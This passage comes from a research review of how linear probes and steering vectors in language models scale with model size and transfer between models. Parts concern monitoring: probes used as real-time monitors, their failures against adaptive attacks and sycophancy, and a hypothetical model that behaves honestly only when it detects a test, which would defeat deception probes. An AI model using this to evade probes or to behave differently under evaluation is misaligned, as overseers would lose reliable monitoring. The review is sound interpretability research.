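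Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) got a different result with newer models. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* compared Llama 3 8B and 70B on traits such as openness, honesty and power-seeking. Averaged over traits, the peak effect was the same in both models, but steering increased the intended answers at strengths from 0 to 2 in the 8B model and from 0 to 6 in the 70B. They describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B one. If the models had been compared only at a single low strength, the larger one would have looked resistant to steering, while at a strength of 5 it would have looked far easier to steer.

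Hao and colleagues also conclude that steering damages larger models less, because the 70B model's answers stayed coherent at higher strengths. But their results on the MMLU exam suggest the opposite. At a strength of 2, with vectors from 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by 3.7% and the 70B model's fell by 8.4%.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) report a result in the opposite direction to that of Ali and colleagues in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Across Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 32B, they found that steering vectors for other traits shifted refusal behaviour more in larger models.

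Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, covered the widest range of model sizes, steering five Pythia models towards one of two possible next words, such as "Europe" rather than "Asia". Billa also measured how well each concept lines up with the model's output, using the logit lens. This measure multiplies a hidden state from an earlier layer by the output matrix and checks whether the top-scoring token is the right answer.

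| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The first row rises steadily up to 2.8B, but it doesn't count successful steering. Billa calls a concept steerable if the logit lens gives the right answer more than 10% of the time at some layer. The second row shows the measured effect, which is as large at 410M as at 6.9B and differs clearly only in the smallest model.

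Still, the logit lens predicted well which concepts would respond to steering. Its rank correlation with the steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models from several families. Probe accuracy was a poor predictor. On Gemma 2 2B, probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. (That accuracy is less impressive if the probes had to detect the target answers, since some of these were rare. Only 10 of 433 sequence prompts called for "November", so a probe that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time.) In another test on the same model, steering from London towards Paris at layer 22 made it place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while the same method at the middle layer changed nothing. Comparing model sizes at a layer fixed in advance could therefore miss an effect entirely.

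How well steering works depends at least as much on the behaviour being steered as on the model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B on 40 datasets. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength. Across the datasets, the two models' steerability scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, despite the models' differences in size, design and training data. On several datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way. If researchers test only a few behaviours, their choice of behaviours could therefore determine whether average steerability rises or falls between two model sizes.

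### Three reasons for a weaker effect

When steering works less well in a larger model, it may be because the shift is badly scaled, the concept is spread over several layers, or the model corrects for the shift. These explanations have different implications for abstraction.

A shift that suits a small model may be too short for a large one. Each layer rescales the hidden state before using it, so a shift's size matters only relative to the state's length. If a typical hidden state has length 100 in a small model and 300 in a large one, a shift of length 30 at right angles to the state turns it by 17 degrees in the small model and 6 in the large one. The same turn in the large model takes a shift three times as long, which matches the ratio between the ranges that Hao and colleagues found.

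In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that the probability of most individual words rises, peaks and then falls as steering strength increases. They saw the same pattern in real models. At extreme strengths, the output stops depending on the prompt. The same strength could therefore be below the peak for one model and high enough to make another break down.

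Scherbakov and colleagues addressed the scaling problem by setting steering strength as a fraction of the typical hidden-state length at each layer. Their best average steering scores were similar in three model families, between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2, but all three models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether steering works better in larger models. If steering has a weak effect in a large model only when strength isn't scaled this way, the weak effect is not evidence about how the model represents concepts.

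Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. Later layers might compute the concept again from the original words and add their own copies to the hidden state. If the output depended equally on four such copies and steering changed only one, the normalised effect would be 0.25. A probe wouldn't reveal the problem, because it needs only one copy to detect the concept.

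In this case, a properly scaled shift should be weak at any one layer but work when applied at several. Ali and colleagues left stronger vectors and steering at multiple layers for later work, so their results can't distinguish this cause from bad scaling. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, which still worked in models of up to 72 billion parameters. That is consistent with the concept being stored in several copies but doesn't prove it. A concept stored this way could be just as general as one stored in a single place, but describing it as one direction at one layer would be too simple.

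McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can return to the topic while researchers are still steering it away. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and added an unrelated direction from a feature dictionary to the model's activations at every generated token. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant answer.

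McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each direction, so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Poorly chosen strengths are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between models. The 70B model started again in 7.4% of its responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters each improved on their first attempt in less than 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 responses.

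Further experiments showed what the recovery depends on:

- An unsteered 70B model given the beginning of an off-topic answer restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. Noticing the problem therefore doesn't require the model to detect the shift in its hidden states, since the text is enough.
- Under continued steering, responses scored 8.7 with no preceding text and 30.4 after a relevant passage of the same length as the correction. The model's own corrected text scored 54.5. Relevant text in the context therefore explains about half of the recovery.
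- Switching off 26 dictionary features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off similar random features didn't lower it.

The evidence for a link with size is weak. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model 41% of the way through its layers and most of the others at about 60%, which left the 70B model more layers in which to recover. They chose 41% because it gave clearer examples of recovery.

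McKenzie and colleagues see their result as consistent with the decline that Ali and colleagues reported, but restarts can't have caused that decline, because Ali and colleagues scored a choice between two lettered answers, which gave the model no chance to restart. Even in long answers, successful restarts in 3.8% of responses would barely change an average effect. Silent correction could be more common, but McKenzie and colleagues found that the automated judge they used to measure it was unreliable.

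If larger models do correct for steering more, that isn't evidence against abstraction, because a model has to represent the question's topic to detect that an answer has moved off it. But more correction would make steering a worse test of abstraction, since a model could fully use a concept and still undo a researcher's attempt to change it.

### Steering in a new context

Even a clear rise in steering strength with size wouldn't show that a concept had become more general. For that, a vector from one context has to work in another. Tan and colleagues define a useful measure, relative steerability:

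relative steerability = effect in context B of the vector from A / effect in context B of the vector from B

If a vector from plain questions has an effect of 0.3 on role-play prompts, and a vector from role-play prompts has an effect of 0.4 on them, the ratio is 0.75. Both vectors act on the same model in the same context, so the ratio cancels out much of what makes a large model easier or harder to steer in general.

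Steering vectors have transferred poorly to new settings at every model size tested. Tan and colleagues found that vectors worked less well on average when the instructions changed, and the drop was larger in Qwen1.5 14B than in Llama 2 7B. Hao and colleagues tried their vectors on 540 realistic user questions and saw almost no effect in either the 8B or the 70B model. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports large drops when vectors from prompts that ask for a style are applied to summaries and emails.

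Hao and colleagues found one hint that steering works better in a larger model. They made each vector from a single pair of descriptions, such as an instruction to maximise control and an instruction to defer to humans, and used the vectors on the lettered questions. The vectors moved the 70B model's answers in the intended direction, but not the 8B model's. Vectors made from so few examples are noisy, so the difference could also be due to less noise in the larger model's vectors.

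The intervention table for LLaMA-2 comes closest to measuring relative steerability at two sizes of one model family. It has no row for a direction fitted on the translations themselves, only for directions from other kinds of text. Such a row would show whether the 70B model responds more to a general truth direction in particular or to any direction that separates true translations from false ones.

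## What carries over from smaller models to stronger ones

Most of the models in these studies are far weaker than the best current ones, so the results matter mostly if they carry over to stronger models. A developer with a new model might reuse an old probe or steering vector, reuse only the method for finding one, or use the measured trend to predict how well a new probe will work. Any one of these could work even if the other two fail.

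### Reusing the same probe

Cho and colleagues tested probes for correct answers on models that the probes weren't fitted on. A probe fitted on the smallest GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2 Medium. A probe fitted on GPT-2 Medium itself reached 0.68 under the same protocol, so the smaller model's probe kept half of the advantage over guessing. GPT-2 Medium's probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on the smallest GPT-2, which is no better than guessing. Probes transferred between GPT-2 and Qwen2 7B scored 0.44 to 0.48, even after the researchers projected both models' hidden states to the same number of dimensions.

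We would expect this failure even if the models represented correctness in the same way. Each model's training starts from random weights, so the 50th entry of a hidden state can have different roles in two models. Projecting the hidden states to equal length doesn't line up their directions.

Probes fitted on one model still work on models retrained from it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect requests a model should refuse. Probes fitted on base models from four families were about as accurate on the instruction-tuned versions, and on versions trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The angle between two models' directions was a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked, probably because a probe can tolerate a large rotation if the hidden states for requests to refuse are far from those for other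 requests. The threshold for flagging a request had to be reset for each new dataset. These results cover upgrades that retrain an existing model, but not larger models trained from scratch.

### Fitting a map between two models

If two models don't share an origin, researchers can first learn how their hidden states correspond. To carry a probe from an old model to a new one, they:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both models and save the hidden states.
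2. Find the matrix M and offset b that best satisfy h(old) ≈ M h(new) + b.
3. Substitute this into the old probe's score, which gives w·h(old) ≈ (Mᵀw)·h(new) + w·b.

The probe for the new model therefore has weights Mᵀw, and finding them requires no labels from the new model. A steering vector shifts the hidden state, so transferring one requires a map in the other direction, from the old model to the new one.

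Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried truthfulness and sentiment probes between every pair of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes fitted on the new model. The loss looks larger when expressed as error. If a newly fitted probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the carried one has 0.88 to 0.93, so the error rises from 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.12. Judging by the Qwen2.5 truth trend, keeping an old probe could therefore lose more accuracy than a 25-fold increase in model size adds.

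The transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vectors, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probes did. Some of this loss may come from the maps, which Sadeghi and Becker fitted on neutral text. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on that text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred probes for five concepts from a 7B Qwen model to a 7B Mistral model, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.97. The sentiment probe did almost as well on Mistral (0.972) as on Qwen (0.975). In the paper's safety tests, transferred probes often matched new ones fitted on 500 labels, so a developer could use an old probe while collecting labels for a new one.

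### From small models to large ones

All those models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens when the new model is much stronger. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a map of this kind exists between models of any size if they share a tokenizer and training data. In the paper's main example, a direction for dogs from a 2B Gemma model made the 9B model write about dogs.

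Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested such maps within three model families. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe transferred from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one fitted directly on Pythia 160M. Vectors that change the language of a reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others when transferred between Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

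Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used Qwen3 1.7B to make a direction that discourages a model from rechecking its reasoning. One network describes a hidden state in words, and another turns the words back into a hidden state. Vitenko edited descriptions that predicted a doubt so that they predicted the next step of the solution, and averaged the resulting changes in the hidden states. Vitenko then used maps to transfer the direction to three larger models, including Qwen3 235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model that is the largest target so far.

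| Qwen3 model | Steering strength | Tokens saved | Accuracy, ordinary maths | Accuracy, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings are similar at every size partly because Vitenko tuned the strength for each model on other problems, choosing the acceptable value whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. The controls are better evidence. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, and the carried direction saved more than a difference-in-means direction computed from the larger model itself (31.9% against 26.7% at 8B, and 30.2% against 25.9% at 30B). So a direction from a small model can work in a model more than a hundred times its size. But this is only one behaviour in one model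 family, and the steering still removed some useful checks or did other damage on hard problems.

### What a map from a small model can miss

Vitenko also used the 1.7B model's description network to describe the larger models' hidden states, but it worked much less well. Rebuilding a hidden state from its description preserved 63% of the variance on the 1.7B model but only 33% on the 8B and 39% on the 30B. Vitenko then checked, at about 960 paragraph breaks per model, whether the descriptions reflected differences between the small and large models in their tendency to start doubting. The rank correlations were between 0.07 and 0.19. The descriptions were mostly about the text given to both models and contained little specific to the larger model.

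In Bello and colleagues' account, each model keeps a different part of a larger shared set of features. If a small model represents features a and b, and a larger one represents a, b and c, a map from the small model can recover directions for a and b but not for c. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit when they mapped hidden states between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Sending the 2B model's states into the 9B model's space and back raised the 2B model's prediction loss by less than 1%, while sending the 9B model's states through the 2B model's space and back raised the 9B model's loss by 13%. Some of that increase is due to the 2B model's smaller width, but a developer who relies on the 2B model's probes would face the same limit.

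Carrying a probe from one model to another is also harder when the label depends on the model. A request for counterfeit money is harmful regardless of the model, but one model may flatter the user in response to a question where another would disagree. Sadeghi and Becker's three models overlapped only moderately in which trivia questions they couldn't answer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that carried probes got worse on sycophantic behaviour, partly because the labels differed between models. They also got worse on prompt injections in long contexts and on attacks that adapted to the monitor.

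*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carried to new models came within 1.5 AUROC points of the new models' own probes when predicting outputs on trivia. But on TruthfulQA, every probe carried to Llama 3.2 3B was near chance. A probe fitted on that model worked well, so the failure was not due to a missing signal. Llama 3.2 3B was the least accurate model on those questions, so carrying probes to a weaker model may be harder than carrying them to a stronger one. The GPT-2 result also suggests this.

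### Relations carry over better than coordinates

Hu and colleagues found that prompts move each word's hidden state differently, and tested whether the pattern of movements in one model could predict those in another. To predict how a word moves in Llama 3.1 8B, they found the other words that move most like it in Qwen2.5 7B, then averaged those words' movements in Llama, giving more weight to closer matches. The predictions were much better than those made with shuffled weights, both for Llama and for two models from other families.

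Qwen provides only the information about which words move alike, for example that "sailor" moves like "pilot" and unlike "justice". The directions come from Llama's own hidden states, so no vector passes between the models. This fits Cho and colleagues' conclusion that models share the form of a representation but not the parameters of a probe. The method has limited use for a new concept in a stronger model, because it needs measurements from that model for most of the words. The four models are also similar in size, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

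### Reusing the recipe

A developer who can't reuse a probe can still fit a new one the same way, but the old settings may not work. Some settings carry over if they are expressed relative to the new model's hidden states. Sadeghi and Becker varied how strongly a direction corrects for features that interfere with the concept. The right value depends on the average variance per dimension, which was about 0.01 in Llama and at least 4,000 in Gemma, so a raw value from one model would be useless in the other. Nearly the same setting gave the best probe in all three models when it was measured in units of that variance. The best steering direction was always closer to the plain difference in means than the best probe was. On truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means at an equal side effect on other text.

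The best layer is less predictable. In a study of 11 models, Manek found that the best layer for detecting evaluation awareness moved from late to early as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models got larger. A layer chosen on a small model could therefore be wrong for a larger one. Searching every layer also requires a control for misleading cues, because the layer that scored best on Qwen2.5 14B comes too early to represent being tested.

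Cho and colleagues also write that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, but this trend comes mainly from the old GPT-2 models, whose last layers were best. In Qwen2, the best layer for correctness moved later, from 61% of the depth at 1.5B to 75% at 7B. Wu and Wei's best layers for truth stayed at similar relative depths across Qwen2.5 models. The exact layer may matter little. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at 44% of the depth in advance, and in each model its average AUROC over three concepts was within 0.004 of the best of ten layers. Choosing a layer by relative depth seems a reasonable starting point for familiar concepts, though not for evaluation awareness.

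### Probes on deployed frontier models

Developers' use of probes is evidence that the recipe still works on frontier models. Wu and Wei, one of whom works at Anthropic, describe probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Their all-layer probe comes from Constitutional Classifiers++, a system designed for production. They also write that each new model needs its own probe, which is consistent with the experimental finding that only the recipe is reusable.

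The use of probes in production doesn't show that they keep improving with model size or that they find more general concepts in larger models. A probe can be worth using because it takes much less compute than a separate classifier, even if it is no more accurate than a probe on a smaller model. Wu and Wei's comparison of earlier studies lists the work on Constitutional Classifiers++ as varying the number of labels and the probe design, but not the model size. The evidence on how probes change with model size therefore comes almost entirely from open models.

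### Predicting the next model

A trend that fits existing data may still predict badly, so Wu and Wei fitted their laws to the smallest models in a family (at least three) and predicted the error of the next one. With the largest number of labels, the size law's prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Fitting to more model sizes improved the predictions. On Qwen2.5, the share within 0.02 rose from 7 of 12 with three models to 10 of 12 with six.

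A tolerance of 0.02 is loose when the error itself may be 0.03, and neighbouring models often have similar errors. Wu and Wei therefore also compared the law with a baseline that assumes the next model has the same error as the last. The law's predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline.

The harder test is to predict across several model sizes. Wu and Wei fitted the size law only on Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, and the table shows the share of predictions that were within 0.02. Each row covers 11 combinations of task and probe.

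| Predicted model | Size law | No change from 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

For the 32B and 72B models together, the law succeeds in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the assumption of no change. The law has no advantage over that assumption at 7B, but its accuracy is about the same at 72B, which is 24 times the size of the largest model used in the fit. The exact fit matters less than the assumption that error falls by a constant proportion. A power law drawn through just the 1.5B and 3B models was within 0.02 in 59% of cases, while a straight line for the error itself was that close in only 14%.

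Predictions were worse when labels were scarce. Across whole learning curves for the 32B and 72B models, 39% of predictions were within 0.02 of the actual value, compared with 9% when assuming no change. The laws could still guide practical choices. When fitted on Qwen2.5 models up to 14B, they predicted that the all-layer probe for truth would overtake the last-token probe on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

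### How far the trend can be extended

If the Qwen2.5 trend line for truth continued to a trillion parameters, the error would be about 0.033. Extrapolating from the 72B model's measured error of 0.056, with the range of slopes found for three neighbouring models, gives 0.027 to 0.043. Even an error of 0.043 would be lower than that of any Qwen2.5 model.

This calculation is reliable only if nothing else changes. The largest models used to test the laws are open models with 72 billion parameters. The constants also differ between families, so a developer needs several smaller models from the same family to fit them. Outsiders usually can't do this for the leading closed models, and they often don't know those models' sizes either.

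A fixed test also can't show what happens with concepts that small models lack. If three small models are all at chance on a concept, the fitted law will predict chance for the next one, even if that model is the first to learn it. Wu and Wei's jailbreak data could be used to test this, because four of its 261 wrappers encode the request, for example with rot13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A small model that can't decode the text can't represent whether the request is harmful. Scoring these examples separately at each size would show whether the error falls along the usual line or drops suddenly when a model learns the code. The other 257 wrappers would hide such a drop in the overall score.

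Another problem arises if a model represents that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a developer wants a probe for deception, but the new model answers honestly whenever it represents that it is being tested. The developer may then have to use role-played lies as positive examples, and the probe may learn to detect role-play. As models get larger, the probe's error on further role-played lies could keep falling as the law predicts, while its error on real deception stays high. Manek reports that probes separated tests from real use more clearly than the models' own answers did. Vocabulary may explain some of those results, but they are a reason not to assume that a model doesn't represent being tested just because it doesn't mention it.

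### Two inferences from the same results

An optimistic reading of these results is that probes will work at least as well on the next model. The recipe has worked at every size tested, error usually falls predictably as models grow, and a linear map can carry a direction from a 1.7B model to a 235B one. Wu and Wei's fits on Qwen2.5 also imply that greater size could remove almost all of the error. Nothing in the measured range suggests that probes are about to stop improving.

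A sceptic can accept all of this but argue that it is weak evidence about what is new in a stronger model. Researchers could only measure the trend on concepts that people can label and that small models already partly represent, and a map fitted between two models will favour what they have in common. Probes carried between models have also already had trouble with sycophantic behaviour and adaptive attacks.

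Optimism about refitting a probe on the next model in a family is more justified than scepticism when the concept concerns the text itself, such as whether a request is harmful. The reverse is true for concepts that depend on what the model intends or how it will behave, because the correct labels may change from one model to the next. A lower error on the old test wouldn't reveal such a change.
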